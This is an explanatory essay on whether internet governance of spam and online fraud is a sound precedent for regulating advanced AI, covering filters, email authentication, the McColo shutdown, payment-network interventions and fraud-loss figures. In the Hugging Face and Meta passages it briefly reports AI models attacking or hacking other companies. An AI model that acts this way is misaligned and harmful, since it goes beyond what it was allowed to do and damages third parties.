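# Internet government as a precedent for regulating advanced AI

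## What is the argument from internet government to AI?

Internet government means all the customs, private institutions and state laws that restrain conduct online. No single body runs it. In most countries nobody needs a licence to send email, open a website or publish a program, and some people have used that freedom for spam, fraud and terrorist propaganda. Billions of people still use the internet. Some writers on AI policy conclude that if such an open, global technology could do without a central licensing authority, artificial intelligence can too.

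Specialists usually use "internet governance" more narrowly to mean technical coordination, the management of the protocols, names and numbers that let computers find one another and exchange data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open association of engineers, writes many of the protocols. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit body, coordinates domain names and numerical addresses. Komaitis (2023), in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, writes from this tradition, in which governments, firms and civil society deliberate together. Technical coordination is only part of internet government. Engineers can agree on how one mail server identifies itself to another, but a swindler can follow that procedure and still send fraudulent email.

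Internet government has three layers. The cultural layer consists of shared norms, habits and informal sanctions among users, engineers and firms. The institutional layer consists of private or mixed bodies that set and enforce rules, such as platforms, standards bodies, incident-response teams and the operators of blocklists (shared lists of addresses known for abuse). The state layer consists of legislation, regulators, courts, police and agreements between governments. These layers are kinds of restraint, and each can act on any part of the internet. They are easy to confuse with a better-known scheme that divides the internet itself into an infrastructure layer of cables and servers, a logical layer of software and protocols, and a content layer of what people do online. *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) takes that scheme from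 a paper Yochai Benkler published in 2000.

When an email claims to come from the recipient's bank and links to a copy of the bank's login page, most of the defence happens before anyone reads it. The recipient's mail provider compares the sending address with blocklists, runs a filter over the text, and refuses the message or sends it to the spam folder. If the message gets through, the browser may show a warning, the registrar that sold the look-alike domain name may suspend it, and the bank may hold a strange payment. These firms form the institutional layer. They are intermediaries, which means they carry, host or handle payments for what others do online. Through custom, the recipient has learned to distrust any message that asks for a password, and security staff at different firms share the fake page's address though no statute obliges them to. State law makes the sender a criminal,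 lets police seize the server and, in some countries, makes the bank refund the victim, which gives the bank a reason to pay for better detection. Any of these protections can fail, because the sender may live where the police take no interest, filters miss some messages, and tired people click on links.

Advanced AI, also called frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the systems built on them. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps, often with little supervision. For example, it might search a company's code for a fault, write a repair and test it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model hosted on its own servers, but it cannot recall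 a downloaded copy.

### The premises

Few of the people who appeal to the internet spell the argument out. In full it runs like this:

1. Online harms such as spam, fraud and terrorist content are serious. The argument needs this, because success against a nuisance says little about success against a danger. Figures on losses and on attacks bear on it.
2. These harms stay at a tolerable level. The separate histories of spam, fraud and terrorist content bear on this, and an average over them could hide a failure.
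3. Layered governance keeps them there. The relevant evidence concerns causes: what happened when a provider, a regulator or a police force acted, and whether the harm then shrank or merely moved to another service, country or method.
4. Advanced AI is like the internet in the respects that matter. The speed and size of possible AI harms bear on this, as does the question of whether any firm stands where it can interrupt them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", are more disposed to accept the likeness than people who expect AI to escape human control.
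5. So layered governance should suffice for advanced AI. The AI incidents and AI laws of 2025 and 2026 offer the first direct test.

Put this way, the argument treats the internet as a precedent, meaning evidence about what works. Facts can count against a precedent. The old record may be worse than people remember, or the new case may lack whatever produced the old result. An analogy only helps people picture something. Comparing AI to electricity, for example, may help a listener imagine how widely AI will spread, and statistics about power stations wouldn't refute the comparison.

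The causal claim, that governance keeps the harms down, is easy to overlook. A harm can be rare because institutions suppress it, but also because it is unprofitable or difficult, or because few people want to commit it. If fraudsters ignore a service because its users have no money, the service's rules are not preventing the fraud, and copying them elsewhere will not protect anyone.

Whether the layered approach would suffice also depends on what it is compared with. Its proponents compare it with a state licence for each powerful model, and by 2026 the United States had something close to that without legislation. After the White House intervened over the release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with capabilities relevant to national security, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Transformer's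 *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific legal authority to block the model and no stated threshold for doing so. A defender of the layered approach can fairly reply that an improvised licence is worse than none, but the episode suggests that officials faced with such a model did not trust the existing layers to be enough.

### What "in check" can mean

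People who say that online harms are "kept in check" may mean any of four things, and the argument is strong or weak accordingly.

They may mean that the harm has been eliminated. This isn't true of spam, and no serious version of the argument depends on it. If it were true, the precedent would be strong, because it would apply even to harms too severe to allow once.

They may mean that the harm is falling, but whether it is depends on what one counts. Prevalence, the harmful share of what users see or receive, can fall while the number of victims rises because more people are online. Let the harm done in a year be N × p × L, where N is the number of attempts, p the share that succeed and L the loss from each success. If better filters cut p to a tenth and criminals make ten times as many attempts, the total harm stays the same, so engineers can truthfully report a large improvement in filtering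 while the police see no reduction in harm.

A third meaning is that the harm is bounded: it rises and falls but stays under some ceiling, because defenders spend more when attackers do. This meaning matters most for advanced AI, where the worry is more about the worst year than the ordinary one. It is hard to establish from history. A ceiling may have held for twenty years because defences are good, or because L is small, since one bogus email can steal only so much. Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some crime and that each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The chance of at least one success in the year is then about 63 per cent. That is a superb record if the crime empties a bank account and a disaster if it starts an epidemic, though the defences are equally good in both cases. Harm can also exceed a ceiling that has held for years. In *AI #191*, a newsletter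 of autumn 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the internet had just had probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity, after a leak exposed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, a day before a fix was due. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but harm is bounded only if it stays under the ceiling during events of this kind.

Last, the harm may be costly but tolerated. Society accepts the losses and pays for filters and fraud departments because the internet is worth more than all of it. This is probably what most people have in mind, and it is the easiest of the four to defend. But a harm can be tolerated even as it grows every year. Tolerance is better evidence of the internet's benefits than of control over the harm, and the people who tolerate the harm are often not the ones who lose their savings.

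The argument can go wrong by using "tolerable" in two senses. Showing that people tolerate costly fraud does not show that layered governance will keep AI harms bounded. If "tolerable" in the second premise means only that people put up with the losses, the argument can show at most that people will put up with AI harms. That conclusion is useful only where each harm is small enough to recover from.

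### Two published versions

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, made one version of the argument in a June 2023 essay that *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (Gordon, 2023) describes as a 7,000-word manifesto. Much of the essay, which a16z published on its site, attacks people who fear AI, and it lists the internet among earlier technologies that set off a moral panic. Andreessen accepts one common fear, that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but replies that hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank, making a bioweapon and committing terrorism are already crimes. He says the authorities should prevent these crimes where they can and prosecute them where they cannot, and legislators can ban any new misuse. He also wants defenders to use AI against hackers, pathogens and terrorists. To counter faked videos, he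 proposes cryptographic signatures that let people verify real ones. He argues that stopping the spread of AI would require a world government to monitor every computer because AI, unlike hard-to-obtain plutonium, is "math and code" that anyone can learn from free courses.

The feasibility point is strong against a ban on AI, which Andreessen was attacking, but weaker against rules for the few firms that can afford to train the most capable models. An act can also be illegal and still common. Bank fraud has always been a crime, but Andreessen does not discuss the fraud statistics needed to judge whether the law holds it down. Citing him in support of internet government is awkward for another reason, which is that he relies on the state layer and on defensive technology but distrusts much of the institutional layer. He treats content moderation by social media companies as a warning, writing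 that once a framework for restricting speech exists, the slippery slope is "an inevitability".

His firm, a16z, later made the appeal to precedent explicit. In its recommendations for a national AI action plan, it argued that the United States has for decades regulated how people use technology and not how firms make it: no law dictates how to build a computer, but the law forbids using one to hurt somebody. The firm's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* adds that the law contains no exception for AI, and its *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime* adds that liability rules have adapted to new technologies before. The generalisation fits computers and software but not aircraft or medicines, whose makers need a federal agency's approval before they sell, so anyone making the argument has to show that advanced AI belongs with computers and software.

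Andreessen's position has changed little, and in June 2026 he still named regulation among the main barriers to progress, in Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*. His firm's position shifted somewhat in a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, from December 2025. The first of its nine points is to punish harmful uses, but the list also includes a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks. A transparency standard binds developers whatever their customers do, so the firm no longer relies on existing law alone.

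Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, gave a purer statement of the 2023 position in September 2026. OpenAI models had attacked his company that summer. He told POLITICO that the legal system for cyberattacks "is already working well today" and mainly needs enforcement and some adaptation. *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Townhall, quoted the remark with approval. His view carries some weight because his company was a victim, but it is an assertion of the second premise, not evidence for it. His business also depends on open models, which new rules might restrict.

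Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, based his version of the argument on private power. In July 2024 he published a letter defending open-weight models, which he calls open source and which Meta was then releasing as Llama. He cited Meta's own social networks, where, he wrote, the company's more robust AI systems find and stop threats from less sophisticated actors, who often run smaller systems. He expected the same of society at large. If everyone has similar models, he wrote in a passage that TIME quoted, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors".

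However, Meta's advantage on Facebook comes partly from owning the service, not just from having larger models. It can see every account and delete any of them, while nobody has that view of an open-weight model on a stranger's computer. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, also objected in TIME that some large actors are themselves malign, and that countries with weak institutions and few resources face far more danger from AI-powered attacks than Silicon Valley does. Pakistan, where Chaudhry comes from, may not be able to tolerate a level of harm that California can.

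Zuckerberg has since wavered on openness and then returned to it. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and Fortune (2025) recalled him saying on an earlier podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make a release unsafe. In August 2026 he announced that open releases would resume, and Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the long essay in which he made the announcement, expands the 2024 argument into a general theory of safety through balance of power. He suggests that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would corrupt the courts, but that if everybody had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He also argues that defenders will keep bad actors in check because society ensures that defenders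 have more computing power. The essay gives the state a larger role too. Developers would give the government intermediate versions of their models during training so that its engineers could repair critical systems early. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for each release.

Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model had hacked another company. That incident and the attack on Hugging Face both fit Zuckerberg's theory badly. In his theory, the defenders are large institutions and the attackers are small outsiders, but in both cases the intruder was a large institution's own model.

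He is more cautious about biological and chemical weapons, and asks for humility because "there are few historical precedents" from which to judge the risk. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have seldom done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cyberattacks. If that guess is right, custom, institutions and law have done little to prevent such weapons, and the lack of profit would not deter someone who did not want money.

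## How was email spam brought under control, and how far?

Spam is unsolicited bulk email, usually sent to sell a product or cheat the recipient. It suits the argument from internet government better than any other online harm, because nearly everyone has seen the improvement. In 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, promised that spam would be solved within two years. He was wrong, but most people now find little of it outside their spam folder. Custom, law and private institutions all contributed to this, but very unequally.

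### Custom

Spam is older than commercial email. On the small networks of the 1970s and 1980s, a few users posted political tirades or advertised themselves until nobody else could use the channel. Coyne (2026), in *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, describes how other users responded. Some wrote software to deal with the offending posts. Some punished the culprits with insults, pranks, counter-hacking and death threats, and in one case by publishing explicit photographs. Others wanted the system administrators to decide, and on a platform called LambdaMOO users debated and voted on petitions for technical changes. Finn Brunton, a historian whose book about spam Coyne draws on, replied to her in *Alternative Visions of the Internet* (2026). He finds it striking that these people disagreed about so much yet all assumed the decision was theirs to make.

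In 1994 two lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, tested that assumption. They posted an advertisement for their services, headed "Green Card Lottery – Final One?", to more than 5,500 boards on Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups. Angry users sent them a huge number of complaints, their access provider closed their account, and programmers wrote software to cancel mass postings. The couple then published a book on how to make a fortune online. In it, as Coyne recounts, they argued that the network's customs had no legal force and that entrepreneurs could ignore them.

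Informal punishment works on people who care what the group thinks of them and expect to meet its members again. It does not deter an advertiser who needs a few hundred buyers among millions of strangers. After the US government handed its academic backbone network to private companies in 1995 and lifted the ban on commercial use, there were far more strangers online. Informal rules survived mainly among the engineers who ran mail servers. They began to share lists of the addresses that sent them spam, though no law required it.

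### The law

By 2003, thirty-six American states had passed anti-spam laws, by Coyne's count. Twenty-two required a label such as "ADV" at the start of the subject line, so that filters could recognise advertising. Twenty-six let recipients sue. California and Delaware went furthest, with opt-in rules that required advertisers to get a person's consent before sending anything. Congress had a precedent for such a ban. It had outlawed unsolicited advertising by fax in 1991, and the courts upheld that ban because advertisers were shifting their costs onto recipients.

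Congress chose a milder approach in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which bans deceptive subject lines and certain ways of harvesting addresses. It also requires every commercial email to include a physical address and a way to unsubscribe. Under this opt-out rule, a company may email anybody until that person tells it to stop. The act also overrode state rules on commercial email, except where they dealt with deception. Senator Ron Wyden, one of its main sponsors, argued that a patchwork of state rules made no sense for a medium that crosses state borders. Advertisers had made the same argument, and Coyne sees it again in the current campaign to override state AI laws.

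The opt-out rule works only when the sender is honest. Clicking "unsubscribe" in a criminal's message just confirms that somebody reads mail at that address. Enforcement was also weak, because Congress made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the main enforcer without giving it extra money or staff, and ordinary recipients could not sue. MX Logic, which sold email security, reported that 97 per cent of spam broke the new law in 2004, and the internet provider AOL saw a 10 per cent rise in spam from overseas.

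Coyne blames the weak statute for much of this, although she concedes that the states would not have found a perfect remedy either. But if 97 per cent of spam was already illegal under that statute, a stricter rule on consent could have outlawed only the remaining 3 per cent. The European Union has required prior consent for most marketing email since a directive of 2002, and Europeans still receive spam. American legislators' bigger omission was probably in enforcement, because they dropped the right to sue and did not pay for investigators.

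In 2008 the FTC shut down a large international spam network and froze its assets, but it has had most success against companies with a known address. In 2024 it announced its largest CAN-SPAM penalty up to that time, $2.95 million, against Verkada, an American maker of security cameras whose marketing emails had offered no proper way to unsubscribe. The CAN-SPAM Act did some good by getting ordinary businesses to stop emailing people who asked them to, but others had to deal with the spammers selling counterfeit pills.

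### Filters and authentication

Mail providers did most of that work, in stages. First, when a machine connects to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up the machine's numerical address in a blocklist and can refuse the message unread if it finds a match. Spamhaus, which publishes several widely used blocklists, has one for addresses that should not deliver mail directly, such as those of home broadband customers. Blocklists need few resources to run, but spammers evaded them by moving to botnets, networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over, so that each batch of mail came from thousands of households.

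Messages that get past the blocklist go to a statistical filter, which learns from mail that people have already sorted. In a very small example, a provider has 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 genuine ones. The word "refill" appears in 200 of the spam messages and 10 of the genuine ones, so it is 20 times as common in spam. "Discount" appears in 300 spam messages and 60 genuine ones, so it is 5 times as common in spam. If the words occur independently, the filter can multiply these ratios. Assuming that spam and genuine mail are equally common beforehand, the odds that a message containing both words is spam are 20 × 5 = 100 to 1, a probability of 100/101, or about 99 per cent. With "refill" alone the probability is 20/21, about 95 per cent, and with "discount" alone 5/6, about 83 per cent.

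The provider still has to decide how sure the filter must be before it blocks a message. In this example the choice works out as follows:

| Block a message if the probability of spam is at least | Spam caught, of 1,000 | Genuine mail lost, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent (both words) | 60 | about 1 |
| 95 per cent ("refill", with or without "discount") | 200 | 10 |
| 80 per cent (either word) | 440 | 69 |

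No setting removes all the spam without losing some genuine mail. A real pharmacy's offer of a discount on a refill would be blocked on every row, and if such shops use the two words together more often than chance would suggest, the loss on the first row would be higher than the table shows. Spammers can also evade the filter by adding words that are common in genuine mail. If "meeting" is ten times as common in genuine mail as in spam, adding it to the message with both words cuts the odds that the message is spam from 100:1 to 10:1, or about 91 per cent, which is below a threshold of 95 per cent. Modern filters weigh thousands of signals, including the sender's past behaviour and how often recipients press the "report spam" button. These signals improve every row of the table, but a provider must still choose between blocking more spam and losing less genuine mail.

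Filters also had to cope with forgery. The original email protocol lets a sender write any return address, much as anyone can write any name on the back of an envelope. Engineers added three checks, which all rely on the domain name system, the public directory that computers consult to find one another:

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as bank.example publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine that is delivering the message is on the list. However, it checks the domain in the hidden delivery address, which can differ from the "From" line that the reader sees.
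2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server computes a short digest of the message and signs it with a secret key. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from the directory and verifies the signature. A valid signature proves that the named domain signed the message and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. A spammer can still sign with a domain of his own.
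3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes that gap. It requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match a domain that has passed SPF or DKIM. The owner also publishes an instruction for mail that fails, which may be to deliver it anyway, put it in the spam folder or reject it, and can ask for reports of failures.

Together these checks make it hard to send mail from bank.example without the bank's permission. But a scammer who registers bank-example-login.example and sets up all three correctly will pass them.

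For years many senders did not use these checks. That changed when the largest mailbox providers made them a condition of delivery. From February 2024 Google required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to use all three checks, to offer a one-click unsubscribe that takes effect within two days, and to keep spam complaints below 0.3 per cent. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, Microsoft followed for its consumer mailboxes in 2025, and late that year Google began to reject more of the mail that did not comply. By Google's own count, Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a fall of 65 per cent. That figure measures compliance with the rule rather than a fall in spam, since much unauthenticated mail came from careless but legitimate senders.

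The private rules are stricter than the federal statute. CAN-SPAM gives a company ten business days to honour an unsubscribe request and has no equivalent of the complaint limit, under which a sender risks losing access to Gmail if three in a thousand recipients complain. A handful of companies could impose these rules on marketers worldwide because they run so many of the mailboxes. Nobody voted on them, and a small charity whose newsletter goes to spam folders has no court to appeal to.

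### Cutting off the suppliers

Filters don't stop spammers from trying again. Another approach is to cut off a chokepoint, a service that many wrongdoers depend on and few firms supply.

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the people who controlled several of the largest botnets. Complaints to the company had achieved nothing. After a Washington Post investigation, its two internet connectivity providers withdrew their service on 11 November 2008, without a court order. The botnets' controllers could no longer reach the computers they had hijacked, and spam fell at once. McColo later regained service for a few hours through another carrier, Telia, and Spamhaus recorded that the bots began sending spam again during that time, which suggests that the disconnection had caused the drop.

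Estimates of the fall in spam after McColo's shutdown ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. Spamhaus saw attempted deliveries drop by about 60 per cent, and suspected that the lowest estimates came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of records from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Genuine mail stayed steady while spam dropped sharply, but the spam that disappeared was disproportionately the kind that was easy to filter. The provider screened mail for non-existent addresses for a few customers, and the number of messages it discarded this way fell from up to 900,000 on some days to about 50,000. The number of messages caught by blocklists also fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. A provider that already relied on blocklists therefore gained less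 from the shutdown than the headlines implied.

The gain was also short-lived. Within weeks, spam had doubled from its low point, though it was still only about 40 per cent of the September level, according to the security firm Marshal8e6's figures in eWeek's *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*. One revived botnet, Mega-D, was sending nearly half of the spam caught in the firm's traps. By the second half of March 2009, volume was back to its level before the shutdown, according to Google figures in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), which used a security vendor's reputation data, found reductions in 87 per cent of the regions that sent spam and the same eventual recovery of volume. eWeek reported that Google's security staff thought spammers were changing their methods so that no single shutdown could hurt them so badly again.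 This is an example of displacement, in which closing one route moves the harm to another. The shutdown was still worthwhile, since two phone calls brought four months of relief, but there was no other host like McColo to shut down.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for parts of the spam business that might be harder to replace than hosting. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, some from commercial anti-spam companies and some by running copies of botnet software under their own control. They used automated browsers to visit the sites, picked out shops that sold pharmaceuticals, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and grouped them by the sales organisation behind each shop. They then placed more than 100 orders to see who handled the money.

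One of their examples shows how scattered such a business can be. A botnet sent an advertisement for Viagra, with a link to a domain that the seller had bought from a Russian registrar. The domain's directory server was in China and its website was in Brazil. A payment page in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the tablets arrived ten days later from Chennai in India. Closing down the Brazilian machine would have cost the seller very little, because criminals could at the time buy control of 1,000 hijacked computers for $5 to $200, depending on their location. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar.

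Banks were much harder to replace. Only 13 banks had handled the 76 purchases for which the researchers obtained transaction details, and three banks served the shops advertised in more than 95 per cent of the spam. One Russian registrar, NauNet, supplied almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains, but a spammer could switch registrars cheaply and quickly. Arranging a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the processor could keep part of the seller's revenue if trouble arose. The team therefore proposed that American card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to the few banks that served spammers. A researcher making test purchases could update the list of these banks faster than a seller could open new accounts.

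Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners gained a quicker way to complain. As Krebs on Security (2012) explains, the card network's contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country, so a complaint goes through the network to the merchant's bank, which must contest it, stop the sales or face escalating fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales organisations over two years and successfully placed 429 orders. A brand owner also told them which merchant accounts it had complained about and when. In all but a handful of cases, the account went out of use within 30 days of the complaint.

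Results then depended on how persistent the brand owners were. A large software company pursued every seller's account it could find from late 2011, and credit card sales of counterfeit software nearly collapsed. Pharmaceutical brand owners were less thorough, and although some pill sellers closed, others adapted. One organisation, PharmCash, lost its accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia, opened new ones at the same banks, lost those after a second round of complaints, and moved to two Chinese banks. Sellers also began to turn away suspicious customers. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected investigators, a method the defenders had used first.

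This is the best evidence in the history of spam that an intervention can reduce the harm itself, at least in one trade. The intervention applies to spam that sells goods to people who pay by card. It does not stop emails sent to spread viruses or obtain passwords, because the recipients of those emails do not buy anything.

### How much is left

Nearly half of all email is still spam. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* puts the share at 44.99 per cent, and its reports for the three previous years gave figures between about 45 and 49 per cent. Kaspersky, a security software vendor, measures the mail its own products scan, and it counts fraudulent and infected messages as spam along with advertising. In early 2009 another vendor, MessageLabs, reported that 76 per cent of email was spam. The share has probably fallen since then, but the two companies had different customers, so the size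 of the fall is uncertain.

The share that people see is far smaller. Google claims that Gmail stops more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Outsiders cannot properly check that figure, because they would need to count the spam that the filter missed. Coyne cites an estimate of 160 billion spam emails a day. If every provider stopped 99.9 per cent of them, 160 million would still arrive daily. If every provider stopped 99 per cent, ten times as many would arrive, or 1.6 billion.

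If the 160 billion spam messages sent each day are 45 per cent of all email, about 195 billion others are legitimate. If filters everywhere matched Gmail's claimed rate, roughly one message in 1,200 in the world's inboxes would be spam, and each of the four billion email users would see one about every 25 days. Many people see more than that, which suggests that Gmail's claimed rate doesn't hold everywhere, or that people call a good deal of lawful marketing spam. Filters can also stop genuine mail by mistake. If they stopped one genuine message in a thousand, 195 million would fail to reach the inbox every day, and few of the intended recipients would know.

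Spam costs society far more than it earns spammers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is roughly $100 lost for each dollar of revenue, and the ratio would be higher if it included costs outside the United States. According to the paper, the damage would also have been much greater without private spending on anti-spam technology. These figures are old, but they explain why spam continued despite successful defences. Sending it costs so little that it can be profitable even when almost nobody responds.

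Gates's other idea in 2004 was to charge postage for email, which would have directly reduced the profit from spam. Suppose one message in ten million leads to a sale, and the spammer earns $30 from it. Each message earns an average of 0.0003 cents, so a charge of 0.01 cents, about 33 times as much, would make the campaign unprofitable. A better filter, by contrast, lowers the response to each message but may lead the spammer to send more of them. The proposal failed because people thought email should remain free to send, so providers relied on filters instead and have paid for them ever since.

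### Other channels and AI-written spam

Spammers have also moved beyond email. Levchenko and colleagues noted in 2011 that spam on blogs and Twitter and the manipulation of search results already used the same business model as email spam. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026), from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, sums up the past year under a headline about scams exploding through social media, text messages, email and QR codes. Email filters explain at most part of this shift, since advertisers follow audiences and would have found social media anyway. But text messages don't pass through Gmail's defences, and even an accurate count of spam in inboxes leaves them out.

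Language models have made spam easier to write. In June 2025 researchers at Columbia University and the security company Barracuda reported that AI had written about 51 per cent of the spam they examined from that April. The share was only about 14 per cent in attacks where the sender poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The researchers had trained a detector on mail from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which they could assume people had written, and applied it to later messages. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, and the senders seemed to be using AI to try out different wordings. The sample consisted of mail that Barracuda's systems had already caught, so the researchers could not tell from it whether AI-written spam gets through more often.

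Kaspersky's figures are somewhat reassuring, because spam's share of all email did not rise between 2022 and 2025, when spammers were adopting AI tools. Spammers had little need for help with writing, since a botnet could send one advertisement a million times. Their main difficulties were getting messages delivered and finding a bank to take the money. AI may matter more because it can word each copy differently, which would make filters that recognise duplicates less useful, and because it removes the bad spelling that used to warn readers. Coyne cites estimates that AI now produces 30 to 40 per cent of the text online, and the web has less protection than email because no mail provider filters out machine-written pages before people read them.

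### In what sense spam is in check

Nobody has eliminated spam, and the number of attempts remains enormous. Spam appears to have fallen as a share of email, and the share that reaches an inbox has fallen more clearly, but the same can't be said for every kind of unwanted message on every channel. Filters have kept spam in the inbox bounded through the rise of the botnets, the rebound after McColo and, so far, the arrival of AI. People tolerate what remains, and the cost of the defences, because the average unwanted advertisement does very little damage. The few messages that empty a bank account are fraud, and a low spam count doesn't guarantee low fraud losses.

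Spam also gives unusually good evidence that governance is responsible for the result. Nearly half of all email sent is spam, so spammers are still trying, but they are being stopped before they reach the reader. Most of this governance is private, carried out by mail providers, blocklist operators and, for a few years, the card networks. Legislators contributed the prohibitions that the card networks' contracts relied on, since Visa could fine a bank over pill sales only because the pills were illegal. The statute legislators wrote specifically against spam did much less.

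## Has online fraud been kept in check?

The best measure of fraud is the money people lose to it, and by that measure the United States has done badly. People who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) reported losses of about $1 billion for 2015 and almost $21 billion for 2025. In the United Kingdom, losses recorded by banks have grown only slightly since 2020. Only part of this contrast is real, because the organisations count different things.

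### What the figures count

The FBI's figures come from complaints by the public. These rose from 288,000 in 2015 to just over a million in 2025, according to ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) ranks investment fraud as the costliest type, followed by business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, and then fake technical support. The FTC keeps a separate database of consumer reports. British figures come from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, whose members count the frauds they have confirmed.

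| Year | FBI, all internet crime | FTC, all consumer fraud | UK payment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $1 billion | – | – |
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | about $3 billion | £1.20 billion |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $12.5 billion | £1.23 billion |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $15.9 billion | £1.28 billion |

CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the FBI's totals for 2020 and 2025, and the FBI's *2024 IC3 Report* (2025) gives the one for 2024. The FTC's last two totals come from AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. The FTC's figure for 2020 is calculated from testimony to Congress, quoted by The Daily Hodl (2026), that reported losses had risen nearly 430 per cent since that year. The FTC counted $905 million in 2017. Adding the two American columns together could count some losses twice, because the FTC's database takes in reports from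 nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies.

Both American totals leave out victims who tell nobody. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes in 2025* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated the true loss for 2025 at $148.2 billion, about seven times the FBI's total. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-related fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have used the same multiplier for all of them. The estimate gives an idea of scale, but its growth since 2024 only reflects the growth in complaints.

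Reported losses have grown much faster than the number of complaints, so the rise is probably not just a result of more victims reporting. Complaints to the FBI grew 3.5-fold between 2015 and 2025 while losses grew about twentyfold, which raised the average loss per complaint from roughly $3,500 to $20,700. The FTC attributes the increase in its own figures largely to people who report losing $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. People with large losses may have become more willing to report them, but that is unlikely to explain a change of this size.

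Average losses are also easy to misread. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) put the average victim's loss in 2024 at $19,372, which is the total divided by all 860,000 complaints. Only about 256,000 complaints involved a loss, and those losses averaged about $65,000.

Definitions and coverage also change. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025) reported, from the banks' figures at the time, that cases of one major type of British fraud fell by 20 per cent in 2024. The revised figures in UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) show almost no fall, and they raise total losses for 2024 from £1.17 billion to £1.23 billion.

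Losses should also grow as people spend more online, even if each payment is as safe as before. American online retail sales grew about 3.5-fold, from about $340 billion in 2015 to about $1.2 trillion in 2024, while losses reported to the FBI grew more than fifteenfold. Retail sales are an imperfect measure for crimes in which people transfer their life savings, but the gap is too wide for growth in online payments to explain it. In Britain, losses fell in real terms between 2020 and 2025, rising by 6 per cent while consumer prices rose by about a quarter.

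### One scam, step by step

A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force discovered one October that someone had taken over her Facebook account. The thief posted a fake employment badge with her photograph, boasted of profits from cryptocurrency and offered her friends the same opportunity. Her case appears in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, which reprints the two journalists' prize-winning stories about Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

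Meta could have stopped the scam here by locking the account. The recruiter estimated that she and her friends reported it more than 100 times, but Meta took more than a month to remove it. Free posts like these bring in no advertising fee, but a company saves money by not paying staff to read complaints. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them.

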